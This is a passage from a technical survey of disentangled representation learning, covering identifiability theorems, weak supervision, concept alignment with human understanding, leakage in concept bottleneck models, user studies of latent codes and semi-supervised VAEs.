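Locatello and colleagues note that statisticians had obtained similar results in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent signals from a nonlinear mixture. They add an explicit construction of codes that are completely entangled with each other. They expected a similar result for dependent factors, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a model is unidentifiable if its prior does not depend on an additional observed variable.

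The theorem does not cover discrete factors such as square and circle, but these can be ambiguous too. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example, restated here with images that are dark or light equally often. In one model, 75% of images come from a hidden state $a$, which produces a dark image two thirds of the time, and the rest come from a state $b$, which always produces a light one. In another model, dark and light images each have their own state. The two models fit the data equally well. But a light image is equally likely to come from $a$ or $b$ in the first model, while its state is certain in the second, so relabelling the states cannot turn one model into the other.

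### Whether ordinary networks avoid the problem

An obvious objection to the theorem is that, in practice, neither the model nor the data is arbitrary. The *Commentary* acknowledges that the theorem ignores any structure in real data, and that training may favour the disentangled solution over the entangled ones. The diagonal posterior that Rolínek and colleagues studied is one such inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that comes from the method rather than the data. If such biases usually matched the way people divide up the world, the theorem would be correct but have little practical importance.

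Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models. They applied six methods, including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, to seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. All the models had the same architecture and ten latent units, and they were scored with six measures of disentanglement.

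On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. No method was consistently best, and a lucky run with a poor penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

Reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the variational bound and the total correlation showed no clear relation to the disentanglement scores, so researchers could not use them to recognise the good runs. Borrowing settings from a labelled dataset did not help much either. When Locatello and colleagues tested settings with a new seed on the same dataset and measure used to choose them, the resulting model was at least as good as a randomly chosen one in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the measure was also different.

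The theorem does not prove that these methods fail in practice, and they do sometimes find good codes. But they do so unreliably, on simple datasets that mostly suit their assumptions, and a user without labels cannot tell which runs succeeded. The experiment covers one convolutional architecture and methods from 2018 or earlier. A newer design might have better biases, but its designers would need data with known factors to show that.

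### When the factors are correlated

The usual test datasets contain every combination of factor values equally often, but real datasets rarely do. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height. People can imagine one changing without the other, but a model may encode both in a single "size" unit.

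For the collection of coloured shapes, a model with independent priors for a shape unit and a colour unit fits best when it produces each combination 25% of the time. This still doesn't match the collection, and the mismatch lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 0.53 bits per image. The entangled code with a colour unit and a match unit avoids this loss, because those two units are independent in the collection.

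Träuble and colleagues prove a continuous version of this result. They assume that the model's prior treats the units as independent, that the true factors are dependent, and that some smooth invertible function turns the distribution of the factors into the prior. The model can then reach the best possible likelihood only with an entangled code. The disentangled code therefore fits the data worse, whereas in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues it fits as well as infinitely many others. A prior with dependent units would remove this disadvantage, but infinitely many other codes would still fit equally well.

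Träuble and colleagues then trained 4,260 models with the same six methods, on datasets in which one pair of factors was correlated. In one dataset, the pair was an object's size and the angle of view. Of the 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated version, even the one with the best DCI score mixed the two factors. One of its units changed size and angle together along the line of the correlation, and another changed them at right angles to that line, much like the rotated code for discs. Traversing either unit cannot show how a classifier would respond if only the size changed.

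### What an added assumption has to do

Squires and Ravikumar describe the general task using two sets of changes to the code: those compatible with the assumptions about the code's distribution, and those that a permitted decoder can undo. Under a condition that excludes ambiguities like that of the dark and light images, the data leave open only changes that belong to both sets. With a standard normal prior and an unrestricted decoder, these include every rotation. An assumption helps if it removes harmful changes from either set.

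### An additional observed variable

Khemakhem and colleagues remove rotations by letting the prior depend on something else that the researcher observes, such as a class label or the time of a recording. Their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, assumes that the units are independent once this auxiliary variable $u$ is given:

$$p(z|u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i|u)$$

Suppose two cameras photograph the discs, and $u$ records which one took each picture. Size and brightness both have a variance of 1 with the first camera, and only the variance of size changes, to 4, with the second. Rotating the code by 45 degrees leaves its units independent for the first camera but gives them a covariance of 1.5 for the second. The model requires independence for both cameras, so it excludes the rotated code.

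A full guarantee needs more variation than this. Each unit's distribution must belong to an exponential family with $k$ adjustable parameters. A normal distribution whose mean and variance both change has $k = 2$. The decoder must map different codes to different images before noise is added. The variable $u$ must also take at least $nk + 1$ distinct values that change the parameters in sufficiently different ways, so ten such normal units require at least 21 values. If these and some smoothness conditions hold, iVAE recovers each factor up to reordering and an invertible function of each unit.

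The guarantee fails if the units are normal and $u$ changes only their means. Shifting a round distribution leaves it round, so the data still cannot rule out a rotation. The guarantee also fails for factors that $u$ does not affect, and for factors that are still correlated when $u$ is held fixed. In simulations with five factors and 40 values of $u$, iVAE had a mean correlation coefficient above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues generated the data to satisfy their assumptions, so this confirms the theory under favourable conditions. After publication, they found an error in their proof for discrete observations and withdrew that claim, although their experiments suggest that recovery may be possible for discrete observations too.

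### Pairs of images and a few labels

Labelling every factor takes a lot of work, but information that is easier to collect may be enough. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) considers labels for only some factors, pairs of images that share a factor, and comparisons of two images on a factor. It is easier to collect photographs of different people in the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses, and easier to judge which of two objects is larger than to measure both.

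Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use pairs of images that differ in only a few factors, such as two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm, and show that nobody has to label which factors a pair shares. If only the brightness of a disc changes, a disentangled code changes in one unit, while the rotated code changes in both. Requiring the other unit to stay the same therefore excludes the rotated code.

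Their theorem assumes independent continuous factors, a smooth invertible decoder and a known number $k$ of factors that change in each pair. The factors that stay the same must also vary enough between pairs that, for every factor, two randomly chosen pairs have a nonzero chance of both keeping that factor, and only that factor, fixed. If size and brightness always changed together, for instance, the pairs would not be enough to separate them. Under these conditions, every model that matches the distribution of pairs is disentangled, up to reordering the units and applying an invertible function to each one.

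In practice $k$ is usually unknown, so Locatello, Poole and colleagues estimate which units a pair shares. For each unit, they compute the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two images. They treat a unit as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest divergences, and average its two distributions. This always finds the right units if the encoder is already disentangled, but there is no general proof that training reaches that state. Still, in experiments with more than 15,000 models and five datasets, they found that the method reliably learned disentangled codes, without using labels to select good runs.

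Träuble and colleagues report that such pairs can also separate correlated factors, although the theorem assumes the factors are independent. The main difficulty is obtaining the pairs. Video supplies them for moving objects, but nobody can photograph a person at two different ages with everything else unchanged. Träuble and colleagues raise this problem for sensitive attributes such as sex and race.

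They also found that a very small number of labels can correct a model's entangled units after training, whereas other methods use labels during training. When factors are correlated, the choice of which images to label matters. In the collection of coloured shapes, 20 randomly chosen images have a 12% chance of including no blue square or red circle, in which case the labels cannot distinguish shape from colour. Labelling also requires someone to know the factors in advance, which Locatello and colleagues point out may be hard for data less familiar to people than images.

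### Interventions and environments

None of this deals well with factors that cause one another, as when a disease causes swelling. Causal representation learning tries to recover such factors from data collected under interventions or in different environments, such as several hospitals. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews theorems on when this is possible. A perfect intervention on a latent variable cuts it off from its usual causes. If the causal relations and the decoder are both linear, one perfect intervention on each latent variable is enough to recover them all, and in the worst case that many are needed. Other theorems allow a nonlinear decoder if the latent variables follow a linear Gaussian causal model, even when it is unknown which variable each intervention changed.

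These theorems allow dependent factors, a considerable advantage over the pairs theorem. But a model with ten latent variables may need ten different interventions, and an ordinary collection of photographs contains none. The theorems are better suited to laboratory data, such as measurements of cells after different genetic changes.

### Restrictions on the decoder

One can also leave the data as they are and assume more about how the factors produce them. The classical example is linear ICA, which assumes a linear decoder. Independent factors are then identifiable up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. The uniform factors in the earlier example would therefore be identifiable with a linear decoder, because the function that entangles them is nonlinear and a linear decoder cannot undo it.

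Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, use restrictions that also work for dependent and Gaussian factors. Their "disjoint mechanisms" condition requires small changes in different factors to affect different pixels, as when one factor controls a bird's wings and another its head. The pixels each factor affects may vary from image to image. A weaker condition requires only that the factors change the image in perpendicular directions, similar to the directions that VAE training favors. They prove that either condition can identify the factors up to order and scale, but they apply the conditions to a trained encoder, not a generative model.

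Whether the restriction is reasonable depends on the factors. Wings and heads usually occupy different pixels, but an object's shape and colour affect the same ones, such as those at the corner of a red square. Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, is also a problem. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, note that some theorems about separating objects exclude occlusion, while others require an additive decoder, which forms the image by summing a separate contribution from each object.

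### Identifying some concepts and not others

Many of these theorems give no guarantee if even one factor violates their conditions. But an explanation may need only a few concepts, and recent work tries to establish which of them the data determine. Zheng and colleagues compare labelled classes, such as sharks and turtles. In their example, "predator" and "sleek body" belong only to sharks, "shell" only to turtles, and "ocean" to both. They prove that comparing two classes separates the concepts unique to each class from those of the other. This separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell", but not from each other.

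Separating every concept that depends on the class requires a condition called structural diversity. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which only one class has that concept, and each of the other concepts appears in at least one of the remaining classes. The table gives an example from the paper, with the concepts labelled A to C.

| Concept | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
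|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Concept A meets the condition because class 1 has it, while class 3 lacks it but has both B and C. Comparing classes 2 and 1 shows the same for B, and comparing classes 1 and 4 shows it for C. Zheng and colleagues prove that each concept is then identifiable up to reordering and an invertible function. Concepts that do not depend on the class, such as lighting, are identifiable only as a group, unless further conditions hold on how they affect the pixels. A common alternative condition requires $2n + 1$ classes for $n$ concepts, or seven here.

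"Nonparametric" means that the theorem does not assume a particular family of distributions or form of decoder. It still assumes that the decoder is smooth and invertible, that concepts are independent within each class, and that the learned model has no more connections between classes and concepts than the true one. Structural diversity can also easily fail. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that all bark and are furry, so comparing breeds cannot separate the two concepts.

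In their simulations, models had higher mean correlation coefficients when the data met the conditions. The true values were not available for the real images, so the researchers inspected traversals. For pictures of pullovers, they found units they describe as sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. For photographs of faces, some concepts remained entangled. The traversals are encouraging, but they show only that some units look meaningful to the researchers, not that these units match the true factors.

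Yi and colleagues provide a more general framework, the concept modulation model, in which an observed attribute $a$, such as an environment or an intervention, changes the distribution of the concepts $c$. The concepts then produce the image in the same way for every attribute. The framework compares each attribute with a reference attribute $a_0$ through the difference

$$\Delta_{a,a_0}(c) = \log p(c|a) - \log p(c|a_0)$$

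Yi and colleagues prove that if two models give the same distribution of images for every observed attribute, then under certain conditions an invertible change of code connects them and preserves all these differences. How much of the code this determines depends on how varied the attributes are. In their main example, attributes shift the concept distribution in particular directions. If these directions span the concept space, the concepts are identifiable up to an affine map, so they may still be mixed with one another. If the attributes affect only size and brightness, that pair is identifiable up to an affine map, and the rest of the code could be almost anything.

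The same differences appear when models predict new attributes. If one intervention changes only the causal mechanism for lighting and another changes only the one for background, two models that make the same predictions for each intervention must also make the same predictions for the two combined. Without such structure, models that make the same predictions for every observed attribute can make different predictions for a new one.

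Yi and colleagues present the framework mainly as a common language for existing theorems. Using it to guarantee that each unit corresponds to one concept still requires a separate argument for each kind of model. The framework also assumes that every concept value remains possible under every attribute. This allows an environment where red objects become more common, but not an intervention that makes every object red.

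## Human meaning, or when a latent unit matches a person's concept

Identifiability theorems give the conditions under which a model recovers the generative factors, but the person reading the code may have no words for those factors. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a ripe apple, whose appearance results from biological processes that most people could not describe. A code with one unit for each process would be disentangled, and might be identifiable with suitable data, but a shopper, who talks about redness, could not name any of its units. Which concepts are usable also depends on the reader. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient.

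A unit can be unreadable even when its factor is familiar. Suppose discs come in five sizes, numbered 1 to 5 from smallest to largest, and the size unit takes the values 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 for them, in that order. The unit responds only to size, so it is disentangled. If brightness varies independently and has its own unit, the mutual information gap is 1, the maximum. But a person who moves the size unit from 1 to 5 sees discs of size 2, 4, 1, 5 and then 3.

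### The name transfer game

Marconato and colleagues describe a model and a person observing the same image. The model turns the image into a code, and the person turns it into concepts they already have names for. The two can communicate if the person can apply these names to the latent units without changing what the names mean.

Suppose a person has one knob for each concept and a display of the latent code. Turning a knob is an intervention on that concept. If turning the "size" knob changes one latent unit, and no other knob changes that unit, the person can call it "size". In practice, researchers approximate this test by feeding annotated images to the encoder and looking for units that match the annotations.

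Marconato and colleagues call a code aligned if every unit that is supposed to be readable has the form

$$z_j = \mu_j\big(v_{\pi(j)},\, \epsilon_j\big)$$

Here $\pi(j)$ is the index of the factor that belongs to unit $j$, $\mu_j$ is a function and $\epsilon_j$ is independent noise. Each nameable factor must have at least one unit. Two conditions apply:

- While the factor $v_{\pi(j)}$ stays fixed, $z_j$ does not respond to interventions on any other factor.
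- As $v_{\pi(j)}$ increases, the average value of $z_j$ either always rises or always falls.

They prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. Alignment also requires the second condition, which the scrambled size unit fails, so alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement. Many identifiability theorems recover a factor only up to an invertible function. If the factor varies continuously along a line and the function is continuous, the function can only rise or only fall, so the second condition holds automatically. If the factor has separate steps, such as the five disc sizes, an invertible function can scramble their order, so the second condition can fail.

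The definition allows several units to represent the same factor, as when one unit records a temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. It also works with a person's own concepts in place of the generative factors, which can change how a code is judged. In the collection of coloured shapes, the "match" unit is entangled because it mixes shape and colour. But an inspector looking for misprints (blue squares and red circles) already has a concept for what this unit records.

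DCI with a linear predictor can measure alignment, but it misses units that vary nonlinearly with their factor. Marconato and colleagues prefer to test the two conditions separately, using the interventional score of Suter and colleagues for the first. For the second, they suggest a rank correlation to check whether larger changes in a factor produce larger changes in the code.

The same definition covers concepts that researchers extract from a general network after training. But these can align with a person's concepts and still be unfaithful, meaning that they misdescribe what the network computes. A generative model's latent units do not have this problem with respect to the generator itself, because the decoder computes the image from them.

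### Concepts that influence one another

Latent units are easy to use as controls when each concept can change alone. Marconato and colleagues relax this requirement by grouping concepts into blocks. For example, a model may record an object's position in polar coordinates, while a person thinks of horizontal and vertical position. The two position units together then match the two position concepts, although neither unit matches a single concept.

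Mixing within a block is harmless as long as it is invertible and the person can anticipate its effects. People can probably understand rotated coordinates, but a complicated bending of the plane may confuse them even if it loses no information. Similarly, a block that combined the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would be hard to name. Mathematics cannot determine which combinations people find manageable, and Marconato and colleagues leave this to user studies.

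In the most general case, concepts can causally affect one another. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour. An aligned code reproduces this dependence, so heating the metal changes both the temperature unit and the colour unit, whereas painting it changes only the colour unit.

The game goes from concepts to units, but a traversal goes from units to concepts, and alignment alone is not enough for that. Suppose a model has aligned units for temperature and colour but no causal link between them. A user who raises the temperature unit expects the metal to glow, but the colour unit does not change. Marconato and colleagues therefore add a consistency requirement called aligned causal abstraction. Intervening on a concept and then reading off the code must give the same result as making the matching intervention inside the model. Many generative models with independent latent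 units would fail this test whenever the user's concepts are causally related.

The framework provides a definition and theorems but leaves practical problems open. Users can misread an aligned code if they are inattentive or overloaded with information, and a slightly misaligned code may be good enough. No existing measure suits concepts that influence one another. The annotations should also come from the person who will read the explanation, which is expensive when that person is a specialist. GlanceNets were the only concept-based classifiers Marconato and colleagues knew of that explicitly optimise for alignment, and they are aligned with generative factors rather than with any particular person's concepts.

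### Generative factors and the concepts a task needs

Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models*, argue that generative factors are the wrong terms for explaining a decision. Their example uses dSprites, where the factors include shape, size, orientation and position. If the task is to decide whether an image shows a heart on the left, the useful concept combines shape with horizontal position. For finding hearts in the top half, it combines shape with vertical position instead. The images and their factors stay the same, so a fixed list of factors cannot be the right list of concepts for every task.

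Their solution is to build the concepts from the factors. A VAE learns one unit for each factor, with the help of factor labels, and the model computes each concept as

$$c_i = h_i(A_i \circ z) + \epsilon_i$$

The vector $A_i$ contains one weight for each latent unit, $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors, and $h_i$ is a nonlinear function. A weighted sum of the concepts then predicts the label. To interpret a decision, a user finds the concept with the largest weight in this sum and checks which factors it depends on. In the task about hearts on the left, the most important concept depended on shape and horizontal position, the two factors that define the label.

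Across nine dSprites tasks, the method found 93% of the relevant factors when there were two and 88% when there were three. Without constraints to keep the weights from degenerating, these figures fell to 77% and 71%. On Shapes3D, a dataset of coloured objects in a simple room, the method found only 44% and 41% without the constraints. Giving more weight to the task also made the VAE's code less disentangled.

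This shows that a disentangled code can be used to build other concepts. But Sinha and colleagues built every task from two or three known factors, so a suitable combination always existed, and they did not ask people whether the resulting concepts made sense. A concept such as "heart on the left" is also easy to explain by naming its two factors. The objection is stronger for concepts like ripeness, whose underlying factors are numerous and obscure, because the method would need labels that nobody has.

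### Leakage in the collection of coloured shapes

Even a variable with a familiar name and a perfect record of accuracy can mislead its reader. Suppose someone rebuilds the colour-based classifier from the collection of coloured shapes as a concept bottleneck model with a single concept, "square". The concept takes a value between 0 and 1, and the final score depends on that value alone. After training, the model might look like this:

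| Image | Share of the collection | Value of "square" | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 45% | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Blue square | 5% | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Red circle | 5% | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Blue circle | 45% | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Every square has a value above 0.5 and every circle a value below it, so the concept is 100% accurate and would remain so on a balanced collection. But the exact value also encodes the colour, and the final score depends only on colour. To the user, the model appears to rely on "square", although it ignores shape. This is leakage, where a concept's variable contains information beyond the concept it is named after.

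Correcting the concept does not expose the problem. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which marks a concept as absent by setting its variable to the 5th percentile of its values, and as present by setting it to the 95th. In this example, those values are 0.05 and 0.95. If the user marks "square" as absent for a red square, the score drops from 0.9 to 0.1, as though shape mattered, but a real red circle would still score 0.9.

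*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) measures leakage as the information that the predicted concepts $\hat c$ carry about the label $y$ beyond the true concepts $c$:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

In the example, the relevant label is whether the image is red. The true shape gives 0.53 bits of information about that label, while the leaky variable gives the full 1 bit. The leakage is the difference, 0.47 bits.

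Marconato and colleagues define leakage differently, by first intervening on the properties outside the concept list. If colour varies independently of shape, a variable that encodes only "square" cannot predict colour better than chance, so any better prediction is leakage. They prove that an aligned code has no leakage. In one of their examples, a concept extractor learns shape and size from images in which the object is always in the centre. When the object later appears near a corner, the shape and size variables can reveal its position.

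Leakage also appears with more natural concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that labels people as male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its concept "young". *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the biopsy concepts, so the model may encode signs of spread in a variable such as tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread as well.

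### Why accurate concepts still leak

Training rewards a concept variable for containing enough information to predict its concept, but does not penalise it for containing more. Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models have no actual bottleneck, because a variable could in the worst case encode the entire image and still satisfy this objective. Training even encourages the model to store extra information if it helps to predict the label.

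Parisini and colleagues demonstrate the effect with two binary concepts and a label that is positive when at least one is present. When training put moderate weight on concept accuracy, the model's values for the first concept also depended on the second concept and the label. With little weight, those values were distributed more like the label than like the concept. Besides weak supervision, they identify incomplete concept lists, overly expressive concept variables and an unsuitable final predictor as causes of leakage.

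Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that makes each variable predictable from its concept alone:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j|x)\,\|\,q(z_j|c_j)\big)\big]$$

This resembles the KL penalty in a VAE, except that the target distribution depends on the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept, the target's mean is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Red and blue squares should therefore both produce values around 3, so the value should not reveal the colour.

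They tested this minimal concept bottleneck model on five datasets, deliberately leaving some properties that help predict the label out of the concept list. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about these hidden properties the code removed, beyond what the concepts explain. The minimal model's results are for the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Hidden information, ordinary model | Hidden information, minimal model | Label accuracy, ordinary model | Label accuracy, minimal model |
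|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Bird species | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animal classes | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Concept accuracy fell by half a percentage point at most, too little to reveal the difference between the models. On the two synthetic datasets, the ordinary model's almost perfect label accuracy depended on hidden information. Very little of this information may be needed, since with the weakest penalty on Shapes3D only 2.5% of it remained and accuracy was still 100%. The remedy worked much less well on photographs, especially on CIFAR-10. On some datasets, correcting many concepts increased the ordinary model's error, while the minimal model kept improving.

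In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) report a similar remedy without the loss of accuracy. Adding their penalty to six families of concept models often improved label predictions. For a jointly trained model of bird species, accuracy rose from 70.8% to about 72.7%, and a standard leakage score fell from 4.69 to about 2.0. On animal classes, accuracy changed little and sometimes fell.

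The difference between the two penalties may explain the disagreement. Almudévar and colleagues penalise everything in a variable that its own concept does not explain. Galliamov and colleagues penalise information about the image but reward information about the label, so a variable may keep a hidden property that helps predict the label. Their leakage score also mainly detects information about other concepts on the list, so it may miss a property that nobody had annotated.

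A low leakage score can also be misleading when a model doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. In *Measuring What Matters*, an energy-based concept model, which scores how well concepts and labels fit together, had almost no measured leakage because it predicted the label from the image instead. Almudévar and colleagues, using a different measure, found that the same type of model retained more hidden information on Shapes3D than a network without any concepts.

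*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage should not always be removed. Real concept lists are usually incomplete. If "scales" is missing from a list, a model limited to the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles, and its explanations will be incomplete whether or not it leaks. The paper argues that some leakage is benign if the model still responds correctly when users correct its concepts, and proposes training models to predict the label well when every concept is set to its true value.

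This is a sensible goal for a classifier that people use together with their own judgement, but meeting it does not restore the meaning of a leaky variable. In the coloured-shapes example, a person who takes the value of "square" to reflect only shape is still wrong about what drives the score. Almudévar and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding a separate variable for the unexplained information, which would at least keep that information out of variables with misleading names.

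### Testing latent codes on people

None of these measures involves people. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use a latent code. Participants saw a generated example, a target and a slider for each latent unit, and had to move the sliders until the example matched the target. As they moved the sliders, the example changed and a number showed how closely it matched. They could skip a target after 30 or 45 seconds.

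Ross and colleagues compared three models on two datasets with known factors, dSprites and Sinelines. Sinelines consists of curves that add a sine wave to a straight line. The models were an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and an ideal model whose five units were the true factors. Fifteen workers from the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk tried all three models on each dataset.

| Dataset | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Targets matched |
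|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% |

Participants did better with more disentangled models on both datasets. The VAEs for the two datasets had the same DCI score, but participants rated the dSprites one harder, with an average difficulty of 6.2 out of 7 compared with 4.1 for Sinelines. The Sinelines model had recognisable units for slope and height, whereas the dSprites model had units that moved the object diagonally, which confused a participant who thought aloud while using it. Evidently it matters which factors a code separates, as well as how many.

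For handwritten digits, where the true factors are unknown, Ross and colleagues assigned each of 105 further workers to one of seven models. When the models had five units, workers matched 38% of targets with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 51% with InfoGAN and 62% with a β-TCVAE. The best result, 73%, came from a β-TCVAE that had learned from digit labels and had a separate control for choosing the digit. Doubling the units to ten barely changed the average for this model (71%) or for the autoencoder (35%).

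Ten students thought aloud while using three of the digit models, and their comments suggest why some codes worked better. When the students understood the sliders, they knew which one to move and in which direction. Otherwise they tried sliders one after another and watched the agreement number, which one student found easy enough to do while holding a conversation. All the students could name at least one unit of each β-TCVAE, and they often independently chose similar names for units of the version trained with labels. On average, only 20% of the students could name a given unit of the autoencoder.

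The study supports the idea that disentanglement helps people, but it does not isolate the cause. Unlike the others, the best digit model had labels, and being able to select the digit makes the task easier regardless of disentanglement. The difference in completion between this model and the autoencoder was also not significant at the strict threshold Ross and colleagues set for their 435 tests, although the difference in accumulated error was. However, they excluded workers who matched no digits, which removed more than half of those using the ten-unit autoencoder, so its true completion rate was probably lower than the published one.

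Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler test, closer to how researchers usually present latent codes. Another 60 workers saw static traversals or groups of example images and judged whether a hidden unit had a low, medium or high value. This test did not reliably distinguish the models. With groups of examples from Sinelines, people answered more accurately for the autoencoder (81%) than for the true factors (65%). They could match images by eye without understanding the unit, and some true factors were hard to judge. A wave's phase, for example, looks the same at both ends of its range. A row of traversal images is therefore weak evidence that people understand a unit, even when the unit represents a true factor.

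Later research has moved to more realistic images. *GANSlider* (2022) studied how people use several sliders at once to control StyleGAN, a GAN that produces detailed images such as faces. It compared sliders with and without previews of their effects. The slider directions were chosen automatically, without manual labels, as a compromise between random directions and carefully engineered ones. The study therefore tests how the interface affects people's control of an imperfectly disentangled model, not whether the units match concepts that people already have.

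## Building labelled concepts into a generative model

The most direct way to make a latent unit match a person's concept is to label examples of the concept and train the unit on those labels. The unit is then named before training, so nobody has to guess its name from traversals. But people label only some concepts, and often only for some of the data, while a generator has to produce everything in an image or a text. These models therefore usually pair a labelled part of the code with a free part, and how well they work depends heavily on what the free part encodes.

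### Variational autoencoders with partial labels

Kingma, Mohamed and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, divide the code of a VAE into a property $y$, for which some images have labels, and an ordinary code $z$ for everything else. For handwritten digits, $y$ is the digit and $z$ covers things like slant and stroke width. For a labelled image, training raises the bound

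$$B(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,y)}\big[\log p(x|y,z)\big] + \log p(y) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

This is the usual VAE bound with the label treated as observed. The reconstruction term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image from the true label and the code $z$, $\log p(y)$ is the prior log-probability of the label, and the KL penalty limits what $z$ stores. Since the decoder already receives the digit, storing it in $z$ too would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

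For an unlabelled image, a classifier $q(y|x)$ guesses the label, and the bound averages over the guesses:

$$\sum_y q(y|x)\,B(x,y) + H\big(q(y|x)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ encourages the classifier to spread its probability across labels that explain the image equally well. Neither bound trains the classifier on the labelled images, so Kingma, Mohamed and colleagues add a term $\alpha \log q(y|x)$ for those images. To edit a digit, a user encodes the image, changes $y$, keeps $z$ and decodes.

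Even when the labels are correct, changing one can also change an unlabelled attribute. Suppose someone trains such a model on the coloured shapes with labels for shape only. Because the prior treats $y$ and $z$ as independent, it again favours a free code that records the "match" between shape and colour over one that records the colour itself. With such a code, changing the label of a red square to "circle" while holding $z$ fixed produces a blue circle. Labelling colour as well, and letting $p(y)$ reflect the correlation, removes the problem.

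*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) builds a classifier on a VAE. An encoder produces the latent units, a decoder rebuilds the image from them, and a simple classifier uses them to predict the task label. Training rewards good reconstructions and correct labels, and keeps each code near a prior that depends on the class. For images with concept labels, which may be only a fraction of the training set, it also rewards units that predict those labels.

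GlanceNets also check for unfamiliar inputs at test time. The model compares the code of a new image with the typical code of each class, and the rebuilt image with the original. If either distance is too large, it does not classify the image. This guards against leakage that appears only on unfamiliar images, as in the earlier example of the object near a corner, but not against leakage on familiar ones, such as the colour hidden in the "square" variable.

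### Learning predictive concepts from task labels

Concept labels take a lot of work to collect, and sometimes nobody knows in advance which concepts matter. *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) introduces CLAP, a model that needs only task labels, such as the diseases recorded for a chest X-ray. CLAP is trained to find the latent factors that predict the disease, and a person then names each factor by looking at how the image changes as that factor is varied.

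CLAP assumes that the disease comes first and changes certain "core" factors $z_c$, such as the shape of the lungs. "Style" factors, such as the type of scanner, affect the image but have nothing to do with the disease. Among patients with the same labels, the core factors are independent and normally distributed, with means and variances that depend on the labels. The labels therefore do the same job as the auxiliary variable in iVAE. Training maximises

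$$\mathcal{L}_{p} + \mathcal{L}_{cl} - \lambda\rho$$

The prediction objective $\mathcal{L}_p$ is a VAE bound with a classifier attached:

$$\mathcal{L}_p = \mathbb{E}_{q_p(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z) + \log p(y|z_c)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Its encoder takes only the image as input, since nothing else is available for a new patient. The code must reconstruct the image, and its core part must predict the disease through a simple classifier, which was linear in the experiments. These requirements alone do not separate the factors. For example, if the correct score is $2s + c$ for two factors $s$ and $c$, a linear classifier works equally well on a code with the mixed units $s+c$ and $s-c$, because $1.5(s+c) + 0.5(s-c)$ gives the same score.

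The concept-learning objective $\mathcal{L}_{cl}$ supplies the labels as an input:

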